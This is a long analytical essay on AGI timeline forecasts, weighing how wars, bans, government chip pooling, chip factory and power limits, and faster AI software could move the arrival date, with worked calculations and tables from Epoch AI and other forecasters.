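Kokotajlo kept the median and widened the range, also for reasons not particularly related to shocks. He raised the chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 to 9%. His intuition and some private information were reasons to expect earlier dates than the model's, but he also generally wanted to err on the side of caution, which meant later dates. He also worried about relying so heavily on METR's task-length trend, since nobody knows how it will continue or what length of task corresponds to full automation.

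Brendan Halstead, who joined the project's forecasts in August 2026, thought its model was too confident. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He thought progress could be faster than the model projected, because AI seemed to be improving quickly at choosing research directions and he expected more investment. But he also thought progress could be slower, because AI's judgment and reliability might lag behind its technical skill and unknown problems generally cause delays.

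In each simulation, Halstead capped the time between automated coding and AGI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, to reflect the automation of chip research, which the model omits. He also included a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case some steps of AI research have to happen one after another. Together, these limits cut the late tail far more than the early one, because the minimum can delay a fast simulation by at most six months, while the cap can bring a slow one forward by decades.

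### Returning to conditional forecasts

The team had been unclear about whether its forecasts included government slowdowns, so in August 2026 it decided to make all later forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

The new condition makes the source of the late tail easier to identify. The August forecasts for an automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are:

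| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, so a ban can't explain his 90th-percentile date of 2070. Three forecasters who share this assumption and use the same model differ by forty years at the 90th percentile, so they must disagree about the technology and about how far to trust the model.

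"As fast as is technically feasible" is an odd description of this condition because, read literally, it would also require every possible boost, including a crash programme. The team's example is only that governments don't intervene to slow AI, and the model's inputs for computing power and staff are projections from December 2025. Halstead now expects more spending on AI than he did then. The forecast therefore describes ordinary competition without intervention to slow it, and a large enough state programme could still make progress faster than forecast.

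The November 2026 forecast has a narrower condition. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that makes human AI researchers redundant to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An invasion of Taiwan isn't a deliberate slowdown, so the wording doesn't show whether they allowed for an invasion, though allowing for one would make little difference to the date over such a short period.

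They also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast excludes such a pause, and the fact that they are trying to bring one about is a good reason to exclude it. A legislator deciding whether to support a pause needs to know when AI would arrive without one. If the forecast included a high chance of a pause, the date might look late enough to make the pause seem unnecessary.

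Someone planning a pension or a research budget needs the unconditional odds instead. If the team's 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 is subject to the same condition, a reader who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent that should multiply by 0.8 to get 28–52%. She should then add something for any boost that could bring such AI before 2028 when it would otherwise have come later.

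This multiplication is valid only if the original forecast describes a world where interruptions can't happen. Suppose that without a war, AGI is equally likely to take three years or twenty, and that there is a 3% chance of war each year. A model in which war can't happen gives a 50% chance of AGI in three years. But a forecaster could take "if there is no war" to mean that she should consider only the futures in which AGI arrives before a war does. Twenty years without a war is less likely than three, so this excludes more of the futures with late arrivals, and the chance of AGI in three years rises to 63%.

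Suppose a war always pushes AGI past both dates. The chance of avoiding war for three years is 91%, so the unconditional chance of AGI by then is 0.5 × 0.91, or 46%. Multiplying the 63% by 0.91 gives 57%, which is too high because the 63% is already weighted towards futures where AGI came before the war. Lifland and Jurkovic used simulations that contain no wars, so a reader can adjust their results by multiplying them by the chance of avoiding war.

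### Which late shifts come from shocks

Among the adjustments to the *AI 2027* models, FutureSearch's has the clearest link to a derailment. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains why FutureSearch expected superhuman coders later than the other forecasters did, gives FutureSearch's median as January 2032 within the model and November 2033, 22 months later, all things considered. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes its relatively late forecast to research bottlenecks, the commercial incentives of AI companies and government intervention. Only government intervention is a derailment. These reasons explain why FutureSearch disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic, but not necessarily why it moved away from its own model. Government intervention therefore accounts for an unknown part of the 22 months, and possibly none.

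In February 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. This intervention was not meant to slow AI down. Two months later FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. It still considered the friction with government real, but doubted that this friction would slow development much.

Only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make their forecast later by an amount traceable to shocks, and their adjustment multiplies a probability that was already about 1%. Lifland shifted some forecasts later mainly because he distrusted his models, and he shifted his AGI forecast earlier. Most of these forecasters never tried to estimate the effects of wars and bans, so their late medians are poor evidence of how far a shock should move a date, but they don't show that wars and bans deserve little weight.

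What a forecast already includes also affects what a reader can add without double counting. Lifland assumes no ban in his August 2026 forecast, so a reader can add an allowance for one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% already accounts for regulation, so the same allowance would count it twice. There is no way to tell whether this would happen with FutureSearch's forecast of 2033, so a cautious reader would start from its model result of 2032 and add her own estimates of both derailments and boosts.

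## How far chips, power and experiment time limit an acceleration, and what a mobilization changes

The forecaster in the running example put the physical limit at three years, which is about the shortest time a new chip factory needs to reach full output. That limit is reasonable if AGI needs many more chips than exist today. But if today's chips are enough, and the obstacle is that they are divided among many companies, a government could bring AGI forward without building a factory. The limit might then be little more than a year.

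### From a chip factory to a working data centre

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts", according to remarks reproduced by SemiWiki, a chip industry site. If TSMC decided on a factory in December 2026, it would open between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. If AGI arrived at the end of 2032, the factory could have run at full output for one to three years by then.

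Company announcements can make building a chip factory look faster than it is. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. But a company can announce a factory well after it starts planning it, and the 2028 date is for the first chips, after which output rises slowly to full capacity. TSMC can add capacity more quickly by converting existing lines. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is moving some capacity from its older 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. This needs no new building, but it means making fewer of the older chips.

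More money lets a chipmaker build more factories at once but does little to shorten the wait for each. TSMC raised its investment budget from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. In September its senior vice-president Cliff Hou said it was building at about five times its former pace, with 17 factories under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad. He added that money alone couldn't speed up the expansion, because construction workers and equipment makers were in short supply. This account comes from DoNews' *台积电建厂速度提至5倍仍难解AI产能缺口* (2026), a brief that the site labels as machine-written, but it fits what Wei told investors. If a government offered TSMC another $50 billion, the company would still need the same scarce workers and equipment.

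Besides a processor, an AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and a step called advanced packaging that joins the two. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Most of the remaining processor production went into other products, such as phones. So in 2025 a government could in principle have had several times as many AI processors made by giving them priority over phone processors, but most of the AI processors would have gone unused until more memory and packaging became available.

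Packaging capacity can grow quickly. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, an almost fivefold increase in two years. Memory production may be harder to expand. Only three companies make most of it, in their own large factories, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

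By 2026 the spare processor capacity had probably shrunk too. Newer AI chips use the 3-nanometre process, and TSMC would be unlikely to convert its older lines if it had 3-nanometre capacity to spare. In June, Wei said that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Where the supply chain has slack, extra chips can arrive within months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Installation then takes between a few weeks and three months. A government that redirected existing production in January could therefore have the extra chips running between June and August. Memory and packaging would limit the number of chips, but the government wouldn't have to wait for a new factory.

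Those chips need data centres, and the largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To estimate opening dates from satellite images, Epoch AI allows 150 days between the finished roof and first operation for fitting out the building and installing the computers. Money has clearly shortened this process. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note that Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. The comparison is a little unfair because xAI started with an empty factory building, but a government could also use empty factories.

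Getting power to a data center takes longer than constructing its buildings. In 2025, developers commonly faced a wait of several years for a new large gas turbine or for a new grid connection to a very large site. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that power stations above 3 gigawatts take about five years to build. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest sites proposed in 2025 planned to build and run their own power supply. This avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the wait for turbines.

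A government, unlike a company, can take electricity and equipment from others. The US Defense Production Act lets the federal government put its own orders first, and officials invoked it more than a hundred times during the COVID pandemic. A project with this priority could take turbines that a utility had ordered years ago. The turbines would still take as long to make, but the utility would have to wait instead of the project.

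### Training runs and experiments

Once the chips are running, a company still has to train a model on them, which Berg and Ho assume takes 100 days. With 6.7 times as many chips, the same run would in principle take 15 days. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and do so less efficiently as their number grows. The company could instead use the extra chips to train a much larger model, but it would then still wait 100 days for the result.

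Before a large training run, researchers carry out many smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models. More chips help a great deal when experiments can run side by side, but much less when experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

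Suppose a company wants to test sixty ideas. Each test takes a month and uses a tenth of the company's experiment compute, so it runs ten tests at a time and finishes in six months. With 6.7 times as much compute, it could run all sixty at once and finish in one month. But if the ideas come in six rounds, and researchers need the results of each round to design the next, the work would still take six months. The company could test 67 ideas in each round instead of ten, and would probably find better ones.

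Nobody has measured well how much AI research is like the second case. Berg and Ho note that companies normally build up to a much larger model through intermediate runs, which they use to find problems. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected, but one failed or delayed model is weak evidence about the general rate. Halstead's allowance for a six-month minimum is a judgment about the same question, and it implies that he doesn't expect sequential experiments to add years.

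### How fast computing power is growing

To convert extra computing power into time saved, a forecaster needs to know how fast computing power would have grown anyway. Epoch AI's growth figures differ a lot from one quantity to another. Those below come from its *Data Insights*, its data centre pages, its study of AI companies and its summary of its main findings, all current in late 2026.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
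|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power of all AI chips, latest year | 2.6 times |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times |
| Computing power used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |

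(The data centre figures come from doubling times of ten and seven months.) Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

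In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold, compared with the usual 2.5 times a year. Customers drove this growth rather than a government, but it shows that output can jump in much less time than it takes to build a factory. Output probably can't jump as far again, because AI chip production was small enough in 2023 to expand by taking capacity from other products, and by 2025 it already used nearly all of the suitable memory and packaging.

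The leading companies' computing power is growing faster than the world's total, which is possible only if they use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates the limit. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% within five years. Their growth will then have to slow to the chip industry's rate, unless the industry speeds up. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth.

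In 2024 Epoch AI looked mainly at whether physical limits would stop training runs from growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, argued that chips, power and investment could all keep up until then. Data centres have since passed one gigawatt and spending has kept rising, so the physical build-out has gone much as Epoch AI said it could. The worry in 2026 is that the leading companies will run out of chips to rent from others.

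Private finance might also run short. Epoch AI found in June that the five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If lenders lost confidence, government money could keep the build-out going. But that would only keep AI on its baseline schedule, so a forecaster whose baseline already assumes continued investment shouldn't count it as an acceleration.

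### Chips already installed

The limits discussed so far mostly affect the supply of new chips. But a government can also redirect existing chips, which are already installed in buildings with electricity.

A government programme can gain only a little time by raising chip production. Suppose the government pays for enough new factories to raise world output of AI chips by half, starting at the end of 2029, which would be an enormous achievement. If output would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 47% more AI computing power at the end of 2032 than on the baseline. At that growth rate, the baseline would reach the same level five months later.

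Now suppose a company has 15% of the world's AI computing power, and a government gives it the other 85%. It gains 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7 times, straight away. At 2.5 times a year, growth of 6.7 times takes

ln 6.7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years

so the company gets two years of growth at once, with no new factory. In general, multiplying computing power by *J* when it grows by a factor of *g* each year saves ln *J* / ln *g* years of growth.

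The 15% is hypothetical but close to the truth. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one is the power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2025 companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which somewhere between 12 and 16 million were running. Its median estimates for the five largest users among AI developers were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
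|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

OpenAI therefore had 11% to 15% of the computing power in use, and all five together had about 6.1 million, probably less than half of the total. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially rough because Google and Meta use many of their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

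No government could take over every chip in the world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China. If the US government had merged the five developers at the end of 2025, the combined project would have had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If it had taken every AI chip in the country, the project would have had 5 to 6.6 times as much as OpenAI. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the merger equals about 1.4 years of growth and the takeover about 1.7 to 2.1 years.

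The right growth rate for this calculation depends on the company. The world's supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate to use for a company whose share of the world's chips has stopped rising. OpenAI's own computing power was growing fourfold a year, and that rate fits a company that is still buying or renting its way to a larger share. At the fourfold rate, 6.7 times as much computing power equals only 1.4 years of growth, and merging the five developers equals only eleven months.

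Pooling computing power in one project gives the largest boost if it happens soon, because the leading company's share may be growing anyway. Suppose a company has 15% of the world's computing power, and its supply grows fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5 times. After two years it has 38%, and giving it everything would multiply its computing power by 2.6, which is worth about one year of growth at the 2.5 rate. After four years it would have nearly all of the world's chips, and a government would have almost nothing left to give it. Competition will stop any company from getting that far. But if its share would have settled at 40%, then by the time AGI is due, a project that took everything would be only a year ahead in computing power. Some of the gain from pooling is growth that the leading company would have had later anyway.

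AI software also becomes more efficient each year, and what a developer can do depends on effective compute, the product of computing power and software efficiency. If software efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and a one-off 6.7-fold gain in chips is worth about eleven months of progress instead of two years. The extra chips would also let researchers run more experiments and improve the software faster, so the actual gain would be somewhere between eleven months and two years. Where it falls depends on whether research is short of chips or of people, which the next section discusses.

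For a long forecast, the most important fact about the gain from pooling chips is that it happens only once. Pooling saves about two years, which is a third of a six-year wait but only a twelfth of the wait if AGI is expected in 2050. Saving much more would require chips or software to improve much faster for many years, and putting existing chips under one owner doesn't directly speed up either.

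### How large a US project could be

Berg and Ho made the most specific estimate of what a state project could do. They imagine the US government starting a programme that pools private companies' chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo reached about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

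They then estimate in two ways how large a model the project could train by the end of 2027. In the first, three years of Apollo-level spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. In the second, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and assume that the project gets those chips, which gives about 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and about two years ahead of the trend in training runs.

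The two methods agree because Apollo-level spending was roughly what American companies were going to spend anyway. So most of the two years comes from putting the chips in one place to train one very large model. Berg and Ho say that combining the companies' computing power without much other help would probably gain about a year.

Money has become even less important. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, well above Apollo's peak. With TSMC short of capacity, a government that added Apollo-level spending to this could push up prices without getting many more chips.

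The chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. If the world's total kept growing 2.6-fold a year through 2026, and the chips sold in the last quarter are not yet installed, about 41 million H100-equivalents are now running. The American share, 72%, is about 30 million, slightly more than Berg and Ho's project would have had a year from now. This is an extrapolation, and some of those chips are old or poorly suited to training. Still, if a project began today, roughly the computing power they had in mind would already be running in other people's data centres.

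Electricity would be a problem only if the project put all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho take that as their hardest case and calculate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think this is manageable. Companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power in 2027 that had not been planned in 2021, and the project could claim it for about $8 billion plus a premium for speed. It could also expand the site at Abilene, using 2% of Texas's generating capacity, or the one at Homer City, using 6% of Pennsylvania's.

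Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100-equivalents looks too low. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Even if the whole stock of chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years, 27 million would need about 15 gigawatts, twice the estimate. Even 7.4 gigawatts is about three times the capacity of the largest site under construction, and building that much by the end of 2027 now seems out of reach, whatever a government does about turbines.

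A project could avoid most of this by leaving the chips where they are. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Experiments can run at separate sites without much loss, and the large training run could use a few of the biggest sites. The model would be smaller than the one Berg and Ho describe, but the researchers would have several times their current computing power within months.

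### What a merger would cost

A project would take chips that are already in use. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run its products for around a billion users. The government could roughly double OpenAI's research computing power by closing ChatGPT and the company's other products, without taking chips from any other company. That is worth nine months at the 2.5 rate, but it would end most of OpenAI's income. Businesses that lost their access couldn't easily buy it elsewhere, because the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026 and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a serious shortage is probably near.

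Large blocks of computing power can move between companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The price was very high, but the deal didn't require legislation. Using every company's chips for one project is harder because the chips differ. Google and Amazon each design their own, Anthropic uses Amazon's heavily, and most other companies buy from Nvidia. Software tuned for one kind of chip can run badly on another until engineers rewrite parts of it.

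Combining the staff is probably harder still. The companies have different methods, and each has people who joined it because they didn't want to work for one of the others. A state project would also require secrecy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China's ruling party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The claim is hard to check, but a government that believed it would want to vet researchers before admitting them and stop teams from talking freely about their results. Some researchers, particularly foreign citizens, would fail the checks, and others would leave because they objected to the project or disliked the rules.

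These costs can cancel much of the gain. Suppose pooling chips cuts two years from the six-year baseline, leaving four years of work at the normal pace. The merger takes a year, during which research goes at half speed, so 3.5 years of work remain. Secrecy and lost staff then slow progress by 15%, so the remaining work takes 4.1 years. AGI arrives after 5.1 years, eleven months sooner than the baseline instead of two years.

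If pooling saves only eleven months, because software also matters, the same losses would make the mobilization delay AGI by about four months. These percentages are guesses, and a well-run project might lose very few people. But the chips bring a one-off gain, while a permanent 15% slowdown delays AGI more the further away it is. On a 24-year baseline, that slowdown would outweigh a two-year gain and make AGI arrive about two years late, even if the merger itself went perfectly.

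Berg and Ho also mention that a war over Taiwan might trigger the project. The government would then be pooling American chips just as the supply of new ones stopped, and getting more chips would be a much bigger worry than the merger.

### Which limits a mobilization moves

A mobilization can most quickly change who uses the existing chips. Within a year or two, it can also speed up building construction and give its own project priority for electricity, memory and packaging. It can't get much out of new chip factories for at least three years, and it does almost nothing to speed up experiments that depend on one another.

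How much this matters depends on how much computing power AGI needs. If the chips already installed are enough, the shortest possible time depends mainly on organization and research. Combining the teams and their software might take six months, experiments run in sequence another six, and a training run 100 days, for a total of about 15 months. All three could take longer, and combining the teams and software very likely would, but none requires a new factory. A forecaster who believes the installed chips are enough should use a physical limit much nearer to one year than three.

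If AGI needs ten times as much computing power as the whole world has now, even a project that owned every chip would have to wait 2.5 years for the rest, assuming the supply keeps growing at its present rate. If it needs a hundred times as much, the wait is five years. Both figures assume that software doesn't improve, and the waits would be shorter if it does.

The running example is in between. Suppose the forecaster's six years is the time that a company with a constant 15% of the world's computing power takes to reach the amount AGI needs. That amount is then about 37 times today's world total (0.15 × 2.5⁶). A project with all of the world's chips from the start would get there in 3.9 years. The three-year limit then hardly matters, because even pooling every chip isn't enough to reach it.

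Pooling all chips in one project does much less to bring forward Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's milestone, an economy full of AI workers. That economy needs chips spread across every industry, and pooling them would take them away from the work that counts toward the milestone. The project could still bring the milestone forward if its AI learned to do the same work with fewer chips or to build chip factories faster.

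## Whether faster software can get around the physical limits

A chip factory takes at least three years to reach full output, but a better training method can run on existing chips soon after someone finds it. If software improves fast enough, the earliest possible date for AGI depends much less on factories. However, companies still need chips to test new methods, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. In the year to October 2026, one leading company's progress roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. This speedup should mainly move the baseline forecast earlier. It also makes extra chips more useful, but a crash programme would have less time to save because AGI would already be expected sooner.

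### How better software does the work of chips

If a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with half as much arithmetic, her company's effective compute doubles without any new chips. Past efficiency gains include removing duplicated text from training data and choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists both as easy gains that researchers have already used up.

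Such ideas start as guesses, and a company has to use experiment compute to train models with and without them to find out which ideas work. Even a successful idea doesn't improve the company's main model until it goes into a training run. The AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered the model's probability of very rapid acceleration, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

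Nobody has a good measurement of how fast software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says existing estimates depend so heavily on doubtful assumptions that relaxing a few could change some estimates almost tenfold. Much of what researchers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. Much of the rest may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A company still needs more chips to benefit from a change that helps only in larger runs.

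### Unlimited researchers with limited chips

Ten times as many researchers can't make ten times as much progress if they all have to queue for the same computers. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p)

*L* is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, and *K* is experiment compute. *R* is the research they produce together, and *a* is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. If *L* and *K* are both set to 1 today, *R* is also 1. The number *p* describes how well one input can replace the other. When *p* is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but when *p* is below zero, it can do so only up to a point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − *p*).

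AI could make research labour unlimited while experiment compute stays the same. In that case, if *p* is negative, *L*^*p* shrinks to zero and *R* becomes (1 − *a*)^(1/*p*). With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = −1, *R* is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so research goes at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers the company runs.

| *p* | σ | Research with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
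|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the first and last rows differ by less than a factor of two. Large differences appear only later, so research could speed up for a year or more before anyone knew how low the limit was.

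Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They fitted two models to the same data and got opposite results. In the first, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, which would mean no ceiling. In the second, they accounted for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced AI models. σ then came out at about zero, so extra labour would add almost nothing without extra chips. The data were poor, particularly on wages and on how much computing power companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu call their result a first estimate and plan randomized trials to get a better one.

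Models of AI's effect on economic growth usually put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, according to Tadepalli. If *a* is 0.5, the ceiling is between 2 and 4. But those values come from how businesses across the economy substitute machines for workers, which may have little to do with how a laboratory tests ideas.

#### Why a burst of research fades

A company that doubles its research output finds the easy ideas sooner and then has to look for harder ones, so its progress doesn't stay twice as fast.

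Suppose that doubling the total research ever done doubles the efficiency of software, and that software efficiency has been tripling every year. Research output then suddenly doubles, and afterwards grows at its old rate. At first software improves twice as fast. But total research now grows faster too, so the next doubling takes more work, and the pace drifts back to normal. The company ends up with software twice as efficient as it would otherwise have had. If effective compute normally grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a twofold gain equals about four months of progress.

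On the same assumptions, a fourfold rise in research output would bring AGI forward by eight months, and a sixteenfold rise by about seventeen. So if *p* is −1, even unlimited AI researchers would bring AGI forward by only four months, less than the eleven months or more a company would gain from having all the world's chips. These figures could be too low if better software lets researchers learn the same things from smaller experiments, because *K* would effectively grow without new chips.

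### When progress feeds on itself

Better software can also produce more research labour. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. They improve the software further, which lets the same chips run even more AI researchers. A software intelligence explosion happens if this loop keeps accelerating progress without more chips.

Whether faster software can get around the physical limits depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If *r* is 2, one doubling of research doubles efficiency twice, which allows four times as many AI researchers, more than enough to produce the next doubling. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of research produces only half a doubling of efficiency, and progress slows. An explosion requires *r* to be greater than 1, and that is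 enough if AI can do all the research and isn't limited by the compute available for experiments.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, compares his own estimate of *r* with earlier ones from Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024). If AI does all the research and *r* stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which gives the last column.

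| Estimate | Evidence | *r* | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% less |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of answering science questions | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% less |
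| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% more |

Davidson and Houlden's model starts once AI has fully automated AI research. It measures research as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the field's leading inventors. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from image-recognition software rather than language models.

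Their central estimate of *r* is above 1, but an explosion at that value would start slowly. With *r* at 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after software efficiency has doubled six times, a 64-fold improvement. If efficiency triples every year at first, it would mathematically become infinite in almost six years. If automation had already made research four times as fast before the feedback loop took over, this would take about seventeen months. In practice, software would reach some limit first. The same *r* can therefore mean a slow build-up or a sudden change, depending on how much automation speeds up research at the start.

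#### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model has AI doing a growing share of research tasks, rather than assuming full automation. Both efficiency (how much AI labour the chips can supply) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

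He estimates efficiency growth from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science and from three estimates from training. Together they imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, and comparing those growth rates gives a return of *r* = 1.07. He measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete, which METR found has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If METR's test tasks resemble AI research, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. On that measure *r* is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

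He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and describe the past. Better data on efficiency progress would help, because none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

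The capability estimate assumes that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty for AI, but a short task can still require an unusual idea. The model also leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli openly says, and this is a bigger problem. He measures research input by the number of staff, so he attributes any progress that came from more experiments to researchers.

A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, used in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows a rough correction for this. It makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total computing power did, then research input grew about threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and each doubling of it produced only 0.84 doublings of efficiency. If the supply of chips then stops growing, doubling the AI workforce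 raises research input by only 0.55 of a doubling. A doubling of software efficiency therefore leads to another 0.84 × 0.55, or 0.46, of a doubling, and progress slows down. An explosion would need a much higher *r*, or better software that lets experiments use much less compute.

#### Ord's case against an explosion

Toby Ord argued in July 2026 that an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. In the original idea, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own code, too fast for people to intervene. At companies today, thousands of researchers and AI systems work together instead, with AI taking over the coding and simple experiments first. Ord thinks coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice conceptual problems and invent new kinds of model, and he had not seen AI do these things.

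Much therefore depends on how AI research makes progress. If researchers mostly try variations and keep whatever raises the score, current systems may be able to do the work. If progress depends on rare new ideas, such as building AI from networks of artificial neurons, faster coding won't produce them. And even if AI matched researchers at everything, he thinks progress might level off as systems become more complex or approach fundamental limits.

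The last of these arguments is the hardest to answer because it amounts to doubting that *r* stays above 1, and the estimates in the table can't settle whether it does. The argument about research judgment is easier to test, because if a company lacked good ideas, easier coding shouldn't speed up its progress much. Four months after Ord made that argument, evidence appeared that one company's progress had sped up a great deal.

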